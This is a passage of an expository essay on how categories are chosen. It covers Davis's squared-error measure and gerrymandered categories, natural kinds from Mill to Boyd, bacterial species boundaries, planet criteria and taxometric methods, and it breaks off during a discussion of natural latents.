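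This argument is a little hasty. In both clusters, the second number is twice the first and the third is three times the first, so someone with a single broad category could learn that rule and correctly predict 4 and 6. But they would still have to store the knowledge somewhere, and changing the word doesn't store it.

Davis grants that the broad word may sometimes be better. People might want to contrast both clusters with a third one much farther away, or the difference between 1 and 2 might be too small for them to notice. But if they already use "Foo" in the narrow sense, a new definition changes what their sentences mean, so "Foos have a third number near 3" goes from true to false.

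### Why some bits are worth more than others

*Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* (Davis, 2021) gives a measure of how good a category is. Suppose a number from 1 to 8 is picked at random, and we can learn either its parity (odd or even) or its half of the range (1 to 4 or 5 to 8). Each answer rules out half the possibilities, so each gives one bit of information. But the second is much more useful to someone who needs to know roughly how big the number is.

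Davis uses *expected squared error* to capture the difference. We guess the average of the numbers that remain possible, square the distance from the guess to each of them, and average the squares. If we learn that the number is odd, we guess 4, which is off by 3, 1, 1 and 3 for 1, 3, 5 and 7. The expected squared error is (9 + 1 + 1 + 9)/4 = 5. If we learn that the number is low, we guess 2.5, and the expected squared error is (2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25)/4 = 1.25.

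| What we learn | Best guess | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 | 5.25 |
| Odd or even | 4 or 5 | 5 |
| Low or high | 2.5 or 6.5 | 1.25 |

This explains why a good category is usually compact, which mutual information can't explain. But we again need a metric, and people with different purposes will choose different ones. Suppose the numbers are house numbers on a street with odd on one side and even on the other. A courier deciding how far to drive wants to know whether the number is low or high, but a courier deciding which side to park on wants to know whether it is odd or even.

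Davis applies the measure to Yudkowsky's factory. He scores each object from 0 to 7 for blueness and for how egg-shaped it is, and records whether it contains vanadium. That makes 8 × 8 × 2 = 128 possible kinds of object. Fully describing how common each kind is takes 127 separate numbers, but Davis's Naive Bayes model needs only 57. In the model, 48% of objects are bleggs, 48% are rubes and 4% are something else.

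For someone who knows nothing about an object, the expected squared error is about 13.63. Learning which of the three categories it belongs to cuts the error to 1.38. Davis then draws new categories with squiggly boundaries, so that "blegg" includes some objects that look like rubes. He calls these categories *gerrymandered*, after electoral districts that politicians draw in odd shapes to win more seats. Learning an object's gerrymandered category cuts the error only to about 4.12.

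If the factory doesn't care about color, we can leave blueness out. The error then starts at 6.94 and falls to 0.69 with the compact categories but only to 1.81 with the gerrymandered ones. The compact categories are therefore still better, even though the factory's purposes have changed the metric.

But even with the metric fixed, the data don't fully determine the categories. Squared error alone can't determine how many to have, because eight categories for the eight numbers would reduce it to zero. We also need a penalty for having more words. And when the points are evenly spread, moving a boundary changes the error little. If "low" means 1 to 3 instead of 1 to 4, the error rises only from 1.25 to 1.5.

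Davis accepted the point about evenly spread data in the discussion of *Blegg Mode*, a short story he wrote about the same factory. A critic argued that the worker should put each object in whichever bin has the higher expected value, and that categories are "at best helpful heuristics". Davis agreed, but said that minds with limited computing power need to know which heuristics are good. He also said that if color, shape and metal varied much more evenly, the best method would probably be to give each object a score and set a threshold. Many objects would then fall just above or just below the threshold, wherever the factory set it.

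### Vice presidents on $9.50 an hour

A category can also be useless because it fits too few features. In another of Davis's stories, a factory worker asks for a promotion and his boss makes him Vice President of Sorting. He will do the same work for the same $9.50 an hour and report to the same person, who is now Senior Vice President of Sorting. When the worker complains, the boss says the title does predict something, since it will be on the staff list and the worker's business cards.

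Davis uses mutual information to show what has gone wrong. Suppose that two-thirds of jobs are low in pay, authority, difficulty and prestige of title, and that one-third are high in all four. Anyone who knows the title can work out the pay, so the mutual information between them equals the entropy of either one:

(2/3) log₂(3/2) + (1/3) log₂ 3 ≈ 0.918 bits

Now suppose that half of the low jobs get grand titles. A third of jobs are then low in everything, a third have only a grand title, and a third are high in everything. Pay and title each still have an entropy of 0.918 bits, but they now occur in three equally likely combinations, with a joint entropy of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. The mutual information is

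0.918 + 0.918 − 1.585 ≈ 0.25 bits

A job with a plain title still always pays poorly, but one with a grand title is now equally likely to pay well or poorly. The companies have made titles much less informative without changing anyone's pay.

The boss is right that vice presidents form a cluster, because they all have the same words on their cards. Davis calls this a cluster in a "thin" subspace, meaning one with few features. People care about the title because it used to indicate pay and authority as well.

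A harmless butterfly species can evolve the wing markings of a toxic one, and a predator that has learned to avoid the markings will then avoid both. If we compare only wings, the two species form one cluster, but they separate once we include toxicity, which is what matters to the predator.

The law article *Sizing Up Categories* also discusses how strategic behavior can make category membership a less reliable signal. It sometimes recommends broader categories, so that membership has drawbacks as well as benefits and people have less reason to manipulate it. For instance, fewer people would want to be called vice president if the title also made them liable for the company's debts.

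### Borders and gold bars

Davis rejects Alexander's comparison between categories and national borders. When the United States bought Alaska from Russia, the sale changed, roughly, who could give orders to the police and soldiers there. Nobody had used Alaska's nationality to predict its longitude, so no prediction got worse. But if an engineer reprograms the factory's computer to call a rube (a red cube) a blegg, the drill that extracts vanadium will wear out on it.

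Davis then asks why an engineer would do this. Suppose she secretly owns part of the firm that supplies the objects. The factory pays the supplier $2 for each object her program labels a blegg and $1 for each it labels a rube. With the compact categories, the supplier earns an average of $1.44 per object. Davis's figures imply that the gerrymandered categories raise this average by about 12 cents. The gerrymandered categories are worse for predicting what an object is like, but they score higher on a measure that also rewards the supplier's revenue.

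Davis argues that misclassifying a certain share of things by definition works just like reserving the right to lie about that share. Suppose a merchant delivers 40 gold bars and 40 silver bars with a receipt for 60 gold and 20 silver. He may be lying, or he may be using "gold" for both gold bars and silver bars with odd serial numbers. In both cases, a third of the bars he calls gold are silver. A buyer who knows how often merchants lie, or who knows the merchant's definition, will expect the same amount of gold. Davis therefore agrees that people can define a word however they like if they accept the consequences, but only in the sense that no rule of rationality forbids lying.

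One could object that a merchant who announces his definition hasn't deceived anyone. Davis replies that a liar whose habits everybody knows hasn't misled anyone about the odds either, so we should judge the two cases alike. This is a good argument that both merchants have withheld the same information. An accurate label would give the buyer one bit about each bar's metal, while these labels give about 0.31 bits. But withholding information isn't the same as causing a false belief. An announced rule is also easier to work around, because a buyer who sees an even serial number on a "gold" bar can be sure it is gold. Davis's argument is much stronger when some listeners haven't heard the new definition, as with job seekers who still expect vice presidents to have power.

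He also allows that an odd-looking category may be honest. Cyanide and hemlock are both poisons, but a mind that knew chemistry and had never met a human would have no reason to group them together. On a map of chemical structures, the boundary around "poison" would look gerrymandered, but if we arrange chemicals by their effects on human health, the poisons form a compact group. Dogs would need a different group, since the theobromine in an ordinary amount of chocolate is harmless to people but can kill a dog. So our interest in human health determines which features we compare, and human biochemistry determines which chemicals are poisonous. Threatening to sue anyone who calls a pill a poison gives people a reason to avoid the word, but doesn't make the pill safer.

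### Words that help people coordinate

Some words are useful because everyone can agree on how to apply them. The legal category "adult" usually begins at 18. A test of maturity might predict much better how people will vote or drive, but people would argue over the results, whereas anyone can check a date of birth. Davis grants that people sometimes settle on a boundary that is easy to agree on even though it fits the data less well. This is an exception to the idea that data choose the boundary. The data show that 8 would be a bad choice and 18 a reasonable one, but they can't rule out 17 or 19.

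Other words group things that people want others to treat alike. One reader imagined a "neural fireplace", a device that gives everyone in a house a realistic hallucination of a fire. If most homeowners were equally happy with a hallucinated fire, they could ask their architects for a "fireplace" and let them pick the cheapest kind. Davis had no objection if the homeowners cared about the experience of a fire. The two kinds of fireplace would then share the relevant feature, though they would differ in whether they heat the room. He objected only to widening the word to spare the feelings of a friend who makes the device. The reader wondered why that couldn't also be a relevant purpose. It could be, but then people would learn about the friend from the word and much less about fireplaces.

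Money and marriage are harder cases, because people created them and there was no earlier cluster for the words to match. A defender of Davis answered this objection with the example of chess. Its inventor could make up any rules he liked, but once they existed, calling rooks a type of pawn would describe the game poorly. Similarly, anyone who learns that a piece of paper is money can predict that shops will accept it.

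This reply works for describing institutions that already exist, but it doesn't help people decide what to create, because with institutions a convention can come first and produce the cluster. A legislature debating whether first cousins may marry can't find the answer by looking for a gap among existing couples, because its decision will change what married couples have in common. National borders are similar, and here Alexander's comparison is better than Davis allows. A traveler who learns that a village is in Switzerland and not France can predict its currency and its police force, but only because governments act on the border.

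### Does ancestry come first?

Davis and Nate Soares disagreed about whether to call dolphins fish, even though dolphins themselves aren't a product of convention. In a Twitter thread quoted in *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins*, Soares offered a dilemma. If "fish" means every descendant of the last common ancestor of all obvious fish, dolphins are fish, but so are frogs, birds and people. If it means animals with a certain way of life, it should cover everything that swims, including dolphins.

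Davis agreed that a short word for swimming animals would be useful. He objected to giving up the narrower meaning, which millions of English speakers already use. A word can have two senses. "Water", for example, sometimes includes ice and sometimes doesn't.

Soares replied that he largely agreed, but he no longer believed ancestry was the one true way to classify living things. When he watches an ocean documentary, he doesn't find it helpful to have a word that covers lungfish and lampreys but leaves out sea turtles.

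In *Blood Is Thicker Than Water* (2021), Davis argued for grouping animals by ancestry. An animal's DNA helps cause nearly all its other features. A blowhole is evidence that an animal is a dolphin, and therefore that it has flippers. Once we know it is a dolphin, though, we learn nothing more about its flippers from the blowhole. This conditional independence makes a category efficient. Ancestry also lets us predict features that nobody used to form the category. Davis didn't know how many bones a dolphin has, but he was confident that nearly all dolphins of the same species have the same number. The category "swimming animals" lets us predict much less beyond fins and a streamlined shape.

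He doesn't think that a category must include every descendant of an ancestor. "Fish" leaves out the branch that moved onto land, because those animals changed so much. "Monkeys" leaves out apes and "reptiles" leaves out birds in the same way. Nor did people need the theory of evolution to tell whales from fish, since Aristotle had already separated them in the fourth century BC. (His observation evidently hadn't settled the matter for a New York jury in 1818.)

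Several commenters thought Davis gave ancestry too much weight. One pointed out that a botanist should store tomatoes with the fruit and a cook should put them with the vegetables. Another noted that ancestry can't explain why dolphins and fish swim with similar movements, which depend on how water behaves. Davis agreed that both kinds of category are useful, but maintained that those based on ancestry are useful in more situations. For instance, people say they own a cat rather than a carnivore.

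Alexander asked Davis to suppose that the first whales were like land mammals in 99% of ways, that today's whales are like them in 85%, and that after another billion years of adapting to the sea the figure might be 1%. He asked whether Davis would still classify whales by ancestry then, and if not, why we couldn't already be in the period when people may choose how to classify them. Davis said he would not, because categories should give useful information. He agreed that there would be no exact day on which whales became fish, but he rejected the idea that people may choose however they want, because they can be wrong about which category is more useful for a given purpose.

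He illustrated his preference for ancestry with three objects, each described by ten numbers:

- u = [1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0]
- v = [1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2]
- w = [3, 3, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0]

Objects u and v match on three features, while u and w match on seven. A rich language might have a word for each pair, but Davis expects people to talk about u and w together more often, because they are alike in a "thicker" subspace.

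But the result depends on how we count features. If the last seven numbers were seven ways of measuring an animal's size, they would amount to one likeness, and u and v would have more in common. Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem raises the same problem in a more extreme form. Davis's argument from the dolphin's bones is better because it doesn't depend on a list of features drawn up in advance. Shared ancestry explains why dolphins are alike in so many ways, including ways nobody has checked yet. In Alexander's distant future, whales would still have the same ancestors, but knowing their ancestry would no longer tell us much about them.

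## Natural kinds as clusters held together by causes

The dolphins in Davis's example have far more in common than anyone has checked. In *A System of Logic* (1843), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill treated such further similarities as the mark of a "real Kind". He thought white things share only whiteness and whatever follows from it, whereas generations of chemists had studied sulfur and phosphorus without finding everything that samples of each have in common. Philosophers now use the term *natural kinds* for categories that reflect a division in the world and not only our way of sorting it.

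The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Natural Kinds* contrasts "dog" and "hurricane" with "things that make a noise when stepped on". Someone who learns that an object belongs to the last group learns very little else about it.

Mill thought that some properties of a Kind simply occur together, with no cause linking them. Most later writers have looked for a cause, and with good reason. If sulfur's color and melting point went together by coincidence, chemists would have little reason to expect the next property they measured to be the same in every sample.

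The shape of a cluster doesn't show whether a cause holds it together. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed that natural concepts occupy *convex* regions, in which anything lying between two members is also a member. This rules out Goodman's "grue", because its region splits at the date in its definition. But Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, object that the test doesn't distinguish natural kinds from fictional ones. A concept of unicorns could occupy a convex region just as a concept of horses could.

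### Hidden essences

In "Natural Kinds" (1969), Quine argued that the notion of a kind and the notion of similarity are one notion, and that nobody had defined either. He thought people can improve on their inborn sense of similarity. For example, a marsupial mouse looks much more like an ordinary mouse than like a kangaroo, yet zoologists learned to group it with the kangaroo. Quine suggested that as a science matures, it stops needing a general notion of similarity, as when a chemist can compare molecules directly.

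The American philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam drew a stronger conclusion in the 1970s. Putnam imagined a planet whose rivers and lakes hold a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical formula, "XYZ". In 1750, people on both planets would have described their liquids the same way. Putnam held that they were still talking about different substances, and that "water" on Earth had always meant the stuff in our rivers, which chemists later found to be H₂O. Kripke argued similarly about gold. Iron pyrites looks like gold but isn't, and gold would still be gold if its yellow color turned out to be an optical illusion.

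Locke thought that the description in people's minds determines what counts as gold. Kripke and Putnam argued that gold's hidden constitution determines this, so a whole community could be wrong about which things are gold. On this view a natural kind has an *essence*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* explains as a property, or set of properties, that is necessary and sufficient for belonging to the kind. Natural kinds therefore have definitions of the sort the classical theory describes, but scientists have to discover them.

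But pointing at a sample doesn't settle which essence a speaker means. In an example that Scholz and Vosgerau quote from Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny, someone who points at an echidna (a spiny, egg-laying mammal) also points at a monotreme, a mammal and a vertebrate. This problem would disappear if each object belonged to only one natural kind, but then most of the kinds that scientists study would not be natural. A sample can also lack a single essence. Putnam himself noted that people call two different minerals "jade".

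The idea that each kind has an essence fits the chemical elements best. All gold atoms, for example, have 79 protons. Biologists have found no comparable property that all tigers have and no other animal could have. Even if they found one, tigers would continue to evolve and might lose it.

### Clusters with a mechanism

In the late 1980s, the American philosopher Richard Boyd developed an alternative for cases like tigers. He called it the *homeostatic property cluster*, after homeostasis, the processes by which a body keeps conditions such as its temperature steady. On Boyd's account, a natural kind is a group of properties that usually occur together because something keeps them together. Some of the properties may make the others more likely, or one underlying process may make them all more likely. Tigers resemble one another because they interbreed, descend from common ancestors and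 face similar conditions. An albino tiger lacks the usual coloring, but the same processes produced it, so it is still a tiger.

This adds a causal explanation to Wittgenstein's account of patchy likenesses, which lacked one. The Canadian philosopher Ian Hacking complained that philosophers had begun to apply "natural kind" to almost everything, including clusters and social groups that did not meet the traditional conditions. Boyd (1991) replied by defending the wider use.

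Yudkowsky made a similar point in a comment about his two neural networks. He suggested that Naive Bayes works well partly because many things have "causal essences". His example was cat DNA, which doesn't mix with dog DNA and produces the visible features that distinguish cats from dogs. He added that the method also works well for many categories that have nothing like a central cause, and that there may be nothing in the world that corresponds to being a blegg.

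Cat DNA is also less like an essence than the example suggests. Cats differ in their DNA, and their genomes stay similar largely because cats breed with cats. Boyd's theory describes this better than Kripke's or Putnam's does.

Other philosophers think Boyd's requirements are too strict. Muhammad Ali Khalidi describes natural kinds as nodes in a causal network, where a few core properties occur together and cause many others. The number of protons in an atom, for example, determines how its electrons are arranged, which in turn determines most of its chemistry. Nothing has to regulate the cluster as a thermostat regulates temperature. Matthew Slater's *Natural Kindness* (2015) offers a more general account than Boyd's. It only requires the properties to form a stable clique, so that finding some of them is good evidence for the rest, whatever keeps them together. Electrons can therefore count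 as a natural kind even though physicists know of no mechanism that keeps their charge and mass the same.

Slater's version is close to Yudkowsky's rule about mutual information, and it is the easiest to apply because nobody has to find the cause first. But people who know the cause can tell when to stop trusting the cluster. For example, someone who knows that job titles indicate pay only because companies give them out sparingly will doubt that they still do when a company makes everyone a vice president.

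### Which mechanism, and at what grain?

Even when people sort things by causes, they still have to choose which causes to use. A mallard drake has a green head and his mate is mottled brown. Two real mechanisms group the drake differently. Interbreeding puts him in one kind with his mate, mallards, while the hormones that make animals male or female put him in a kind with other males.

They also have to decide how finely to distinguish mechanisms. In *Mechanisms and Natural Kinds* (2009), the philosopher Carl Craver argued that any two mechanisms are alike at some level of detail and different at another, so people's interests help determine whether they count as the same. For example, "heavy water" is made with deuterium, a form of hydrogen whose atoms have one neutron, while nearly all other hydrogen atoms have none. For many purposes a chemist can treat heavy water as water, but an animal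 that drank nothing else would die.

This objection is correct, but it doesn't imply that any grouping is as good as another. People can choose among the causes that exist, but they can't create one that links herring, dragonflies and asteroids. Pluralists can therefore use causes to limit how many kinds they count as real. "Hatched first or last" doesn't qualify, because nothing makes those two birds alike in any other way.

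Philosophers disagree about how large a role causes must play in defining a kind. Barberousse, Longy and colleagues (2020) describe rival accounts that range from strict microphysical essences to views based on explanatory or predictive power. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* matches essences with chemical elements, clusters with biological species, and Dupré's promiscuous realism with psychiatric categories. Perhaps different sciences study different sorts of kind.

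### People who react to their categories

Classifying people can change them, unlike classifying quarks, because a person may read about a diagnosis, join a support group or resent the label. Hacking's best-known example is multiple personality. Psychiatrists rarely diagnosed it before the 1970s. Then a few sensational cases appeared, clinicians began looking for it, and unhappy people learned what having it was like. Early patients typically had two or three personalities, but within about a decade the average was 17. Psychiatrists then revised their descriptions to fit the new patients. Hacking called this feedback between a classification and the people classified a *looping effect*.

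Khalidi replied that classifying things other than people can change them too. Breeders wrote standards for dog breeds and then bred dogs to match, and the resulting breeds are as real as any other animals. This seems right, but it means that if psychiatrists find a tight cluster of symptoms, the diagnosis may be one of the causes holding it together.

### Bacteria and the 95% line

A cause gives us reason to expect a gap between kinds, but we still have to check whether the gap exists. Bacteria are a severe test because one might expect them to vary continuously, without gaps. They reproduce by copying themselves, so they don't need mates of their own species, and they pick up genes from other bacteria, including distant relatives.

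Jain, Rodriguez-R and colleagues (2018), in *High throughput ANI analysis of 90K prokaryotic genomes reveals clear species boundaries*, compared nearly every pair of genomes of bacteria and archaea (another group of single-celled microbes) in a large public database. They measured similarity by *average nucleotide identity*, the percentage of DNA letters that match in the genes two genomes share. Of roughly 8 billion comparisons, 680 million showed at least 76% similarity, and only 17 million of those (2.5%) fell between 83% and 95%.

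A line at 95% also agreed well with existing names. Of the pairs with the same species name, 98.5% were above the line. Of the pairs above the line, 93.1% had the same species name, and most of the exceptions paired *Escherichia coli* with *Shigella*. Microbiologists keep *Shigella* as a separate genus largely because it causes dysentery.

But microbiologists repeatedly sequence the bacteria that make people ill, rather than sampling at random. The database held more than 5,000 genomes of *E. coli*. Since Jain and colleagues counted each pair in both directions, that one species contributed about 25 million comparisons, more than the total number that fell in the gap.

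Murray, Gao and Wu (2021), in *Re-evaluating the evidence for a universal genetic boundary among microbial species*, tested the effect of such repetition by simulating a family tree of 3,000 genomes that branched at a constant rate, with no species boundaries. As expected, there were fewer pairs at higher levels of similarity. When they gave just 30 of the genomes two very close relatives each, a second peak appeared at the top of the similarity scale. The scarcity of pairs in the middle range is also to be expected without species boundaries, since any genome has many distant relatives and few close ones. Only 0.11% of the simulated pairs were between 83% and 95% similar, compared with 0.21% of the real pairs.

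They then took the real data and kept only the two least similar genomes from each of 397 species, and the upper peak flattened out. When they tested the 95% line on 3,000 genomes chosen for variety, only 73.4% of same-species pairs were above it, and 83.3% of pairs above it belonged to the same species.

This is a strong criticism of the argument from two peaks, but it doesn't show that bacteria form a continuum, as Murray and colleagues acknowledge. Rodriguez-R, Jain and colleagues (2021) replied that picking the two least similar members of each species introduces its own bias. Human and chimpanzee genomes are about 98.5% alike, so a researcher with one genome of each might take them for a single varied species.

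Rodriguez-R and colleagues got their better evidence from the DNA of bacteria that nobody had grown in a laboratory. Researchers can sequence all the DNA fragments in a sample of water or soil and match them to a reference genome. If intermediate bacteria were common, many fragments would match at 85% to 95%. In a sample from 1,000 meters down in the Gulf of Mexico, fragments matching at around 95% were less than a tenth as common as those matching at over 98%. They report the same pattern in most habitats.

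In their reply, Rodriguez-R and colleagues also conceded some points, saying that 95% was never a hard limit and that the boundary is nearer 90% to 92% for some marine microbes. Intermediate types exist but are rare, such as some strains from soil and water that are 90% to 93% similar to ordinary *E. coli*. Murray and colleagues counted these strains as *E. coli*, while Rodriguez-R and colleagues would make them separate species because they live differently. That is reasonable, but if researchers may always move an intermediate strain into a new species, no strain can count as evidence against the boundary.

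Later studies have mostly found gaps, though in different places. Zhao, Pachiadaki and colleagues sequenced 105 individual cells of a very common ocean bacterium that had seemed to lack species, and found a gap between 86% and 91% (*Promiscuous and genome-wide recombination underlies the sequence-discrete species of the SAR11 lineage*, 2025). Pardo-De la Hoz, Haughland and colleagues compared 151 genomes, nearly all from *Nostoc*, a genus of bacteria that often live inside lichens (*Rapid Radiations Outweigh Reticulations During the Evolution of a 750-Million-Year-Old Lineage*, 2025). Clear gaps separated some branches from the rest, but in one branch that had split many times in quick succession, the values were spread continuously from about 88% to 95%.

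The cause of the gaps also looks much like the ones Boyd had in mind. Conrad, Brink and colleagues (2024), in *Microbial species and intraspecies units exist and are maintained by ecological cohesiveness*, studied *E. coli* and a bacterium from salt ponds. Closely related bacteria rose and fell in number together, which suggests that they share a way of life, and they often swapped matching stretches of DNA. In several pairs from the salt ponds, swapping had erased three to five times as many differences as mutation had created over the same period. (This group overlaps with Jain's, but the work on *Nostoc* is independent and also found that gene exchange holds recent branches together.)

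Even a real gap doesn't determine which groups to call species. *An ANI gap within bacterial species* reports a second gap, inside species. Between 99.2% and 99.8% similarity, there are only about a third as many pairs of genomes as an even spread would give. The 95% line also doesn't carry over to other organisms, since it would put humans and chimpanzees in one species. *Genomic divergence across the tree of life* (Hart, Moran and Ochman, 2025) reports that in 633 of 762 species of animals, plants, fungi and other complex organisms, any two members were at least 99% alike.

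The choice of feature affected the result. Jain and colleagues note that the slow-changing genes microbiologists often use for classification frequently show no clear gaps between close relatives. Average nucleotide identity does show gaps, but it closely tracks an older laboratory test that microbiologists had used for decades to define species. Its agreement with the existing names therefore comes partly from the choice of measure. The fragments of seawater DNA are better evidence, because nobody had named the bacteria they came from.

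### What Pluto failed to clear

Astronomers had demoted planets before Pluto. Textbooks listed Ceres as a planet after its discovery in 1801, along with three similar bodies found over the next few years. By 1851 astronomers knew of 15 such bodies and began to treat them as a separate population, the asteroids. Pluto's classification came into question for the same reason when astronomers started finding large icy bodies near it in 1992. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union ruled that a planet must orbit the Sun, be massive enough to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and have "cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit", which Pluto has not done.

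Soter (2006), in *What is a Planet?*, looked for a gap in both roundness and orbital clearing. Roundness has no gap, because small bodies come in a continuous range of shapes. Size alone doesn't determine whether a body is round, either. The rocky asteroid Vesta is 538 kilometers across and plainly not round, while Saturn's icy moon Mimas is 395 kilometers across and looks round. To measure clearing, Soter divided each body's mass by the total mass of everything else in its orbital zone. This ratio is 5,100 for Mars but only a third for Ceres. No body falls between them, and every other planet has a ratio at least as high as Mars's, so a boundary anywhere from 10 to 1,000 gives the same eight planets.

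Soter's ratio requires a census of small bodies, which nobody can take around another star. Margot (2015), in *A Quantitative Criterion for Defining Planets*, instead calculated the mass a body would need to clear its orbit during its star's lifetime. For the Sun, this is roughly

M_clear = 0.00123 × a^(9/8)

where a is the distance from the Sun, with Earth's distance as 1, and the answer is in Earth masses. Jean-Luc Margot's measure, Π, is the body's actual mass divided by this one. A body with Π above 1 is a planet.

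| Body | Mass (Earth = 1) | Π |
|---|---|---|
| Uranus | 14.54 | 420 |
| Earth | 1 | 810 |
| Mercury | 0.055 | 130 |
| Mars | 0.107 | 54 |
| Ceres | 0.00016 | 0.040 |
| Pluto | 0.0022 | 0.028 |
| Eris | 0.0028 | 0.020 |

Mars has the lowest score of any planet, but it still scores more than a thousand times as high as Ceres. This gap is so wide that the details of the formula hardly matter. For example, if the formula allowed a body only a tenth of the time to clear its orbit, the required mass would be about six times larger, but no body would change category.

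Mass alone divides these bodies much less clearly. Mercury is about 20 times as massive as Eris, but Uranus is about 15 times as massive as Earth, so someone sorting by mass might as easily have separated the giants from everything else. The gap between Earth and Uranus is also particular to our solar system, since astronomers have found many planets around other stars with masses in between.

Π also depends on where a body is. By Margot's formula, Pluto would score about 5 in Mercury's orbit and count as a planet, while Mercury would score about 0.7 in Pluto's orbit and would not. Someone who studies how solar systems develop has good reason to care about this, but a geologist interested in Pluto's surface has much less. Alan Stern and Harold Levison had already found a huge gap in a similar measure in 2002, and they called the two groups "überplanets" and "unterplanets". They still preferred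 to define planets by roundness because they thought it mattered more.

Margot could classify more than 5,000 planets around other stars, including unconfirmed candidates, and all of them also scored above 1. He warns that this may only reflect which planets telescopes can detect, since large bodies and those close to their stars are the easiest to find. Astronomers may therefore have the same problem as microbiologists who sequence mostly dangerous bacteria.

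Margot, Gladman and Yang (2024), in *Quantitative Criteria for Defining Planets*, used *unsupervised clustering*, in which an algorithm groups bodies without labels showing which ones are planets. According to ScienceAlert, they gave it masses and orbits, and it separated the eight planets from everything else, including the moons. They also proposed a minimum mass of 10²³ kilograms, which falls between Eris and Mercury. SciTechDaily reports that every known body in the solar system above a hundredth of that mass looks round, so nobody would need to argue about shape. The algorithm could not sort by composition, though, because the researchers had chosen orbits and masses as the properties that mattered.

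A good test of such a cluster, which comes from Mill, is whether it predicts anything that the researchers left out. *Machine-learning clustering of close-in exoplanet populations* (2026) reports that two of its groups of planets also differ on quantities that the algorithm hadn't used. This is encouraging, although it would mean less if those quantities were closely tied to the ones it had used. Soter and Margot offer similar support for grouping the eight planets together. Soter interprets the gap as separating bodies that finished growing from those that stalled, and defines a planet as an end product of that growth. Margot kept theories of formation out of his formula in case they were wrong, and still found the gap.

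### Types and continua in psychiatry

Clinicians have to decide whether a patient has a condition before they can prescribe a drug for it, but symptoms may vary by degree. For example, American cardiologists diagnose hypertension from a systolic blood pressure of 130 and European ones from 140, and there is no gap in the range of readings that would show either threshold to be wrong.

From the 1960s on, the American psychologist Paul Meehl developed *taxometric* methods to find out whether a disorder is a type or one end of a continuum. Two groups can overlap so much that no gap is visible between them, so Meehl looked for signs of them in how symptoms vary together. One of his methods uses three symptoms, such as fatigue, low mood and poor sleep. Researchers rank people by fatigue, divide the ranking into slices, and calculate the *covariance* of the other two symptoms in each slice, which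 is high when people with low moods also tend to sleep badly.

Suppose that depression is a type, that depressed people average 8 out of 10 for both low mood and poor sleep, and that everyone else averages 2. Suppose also that the two symptoms are unrelated within each group, which is the assumption behind Naive Bayes. If a share p of the people in a slice are depressed, the covariance in that slice is

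p(1 − p) × (8 − 2) × (8 − 2) = 36p(1 − p)

| Share of the slice that is depressed | Covariance |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 3.24 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 3.24 |

The curve peaks where the slice is an even mixture of the groups, because that is where a person's mood is the best guide to which group they are in. If depression is instead a matter of degree, people in every slice still differ in severity, and the curve stays roughly flat.

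Real curves are harder to read because severe symptoms are rare, and the resulting lopsided scores can produce a rise at one end that looks like a small type. Researchers now simulate two data sets with the same lopsided scores, one from types and one from a continuum, and check which one's curve is closer to the real curve. They summarize the comparison with an index, d/(d + c), where d is the real curve's distance from the continuum's curve and c is its distance from the types' curve. The index is 1 for a perfect match with types and 0 for a perfect match with a continuum, and values near 0.5 are ambiguous.

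In *Dimensions over Categories*, Haslam and colleagues (2020) combined 317 findings from 183 articles that used this index. Findings of a continuum outnumbered findings of a type five to one, and disorders were no more likely to be types than ordinary differences in personality. None of the 17 areas they looked at favored types overall. The best remaining candidates for types included autism, alcohol use disorder and problem gambling. Older studies that had not used the index were much more likely to find types, and Haslam and colleagues concluded that many of those types were spurious.

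This is strong evidence that most psychiatric diagnoses don't mark gaps in symptoms. Even some of the diagnoses that seem to mark gaps may not. Many people never drink, for instance, and their zeros on every question about alcohol could make them look like a separate group. Sampling can mislead psychologists too. A researcher who combines hospital patients with healthy students may find a separate type only because she left out most of the people in between.

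A continuum of symptoms can also hide a type with its own cause. Intelligence test scores vary continuously, and a score alone can't show whether someone has Down syndrome. Most people with Down syndrome have 47 chromosomes instead of 46, but nobody knew this until researchers in Paris counted the chromosomes in 1959.

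## Natural latents: clusters defined without a metric

Clustering finds groups only after someone has supplied the features. For example, nobody could compare people by their chromosomes until someone thought of counting chromosomes. Davis says people select features to suit their purposes, but they can select only from features they have already thought of.

John Wentworth, who works on the theory of how minds form concepts, commented on Davis's essay about gerrymandered categories. He called "clusters in thingspace" a metaphor, because we aren't told which features to use as the axes of thingspace, and "figuring out what features to use is most of the problem". He thought it was a metaphor for conditional independence. Two variables are conditionally independent if, once we know a third, learning one gives us no more information about the other.

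In reply, Davis admitted that his own metric, squared error, was ad hoc. By that metric, 2 is closer to 3 than to 12,342, but someone who cares only whether a number is odd or even would put 2 closer to 12,342. He hoped for a theorem showing that the choice of metric matters no more than the choice of base for a logarithm, which changes only the units of information.

Davis still didn't see where features come from. He listed ten pairs of numbers, starting with (6.94, 3.96), and imagined an AI receiving them from its sensors. The AI could work out that the pairs look like independent draws from a bell-shaped cloud centered on (2, −1), and form a concept of that cloud. But something had already turned the raw data, such as camera pixels, into pairs. Davis asked whether the AI could find features just by transforming the pixels until patterns of conditional independence appeared. "Roughly speaking,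 yes," Wentworth answered. The AI would then look for higher-level features that make the first ones independent, and so on. If Wentworth is right, an AI can discover the features in the world as well as the gaps between clusters.

### Independent features and independent members

Yudkowsky had also used conditional independence to explain categories, but he used Naive Bayes, in which the features of a single thing are independent given its category. In Wentworth's account, the members of a cluster are independent of one another given the cluster's summary statistics, such as its average and spread.

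Mass and volume are correlated among robins, which violates the Naive Bayes assumption that traits are independent within a category. But someone who already knows how mass and volume vary among robins learns nothing about one robin by weighing another, unless the two are close relatives.

Suppose a naturalist finds an unfamiliar species of bird on an island. She thinks it equally likely that 90% of them are brown or that only 10% are. The first bird she sees therefore has a 50% chance of being brown. If it is brown, she becomes 90% sure that the species is mostly brown, and the chance that the next bird is brown rises to

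0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

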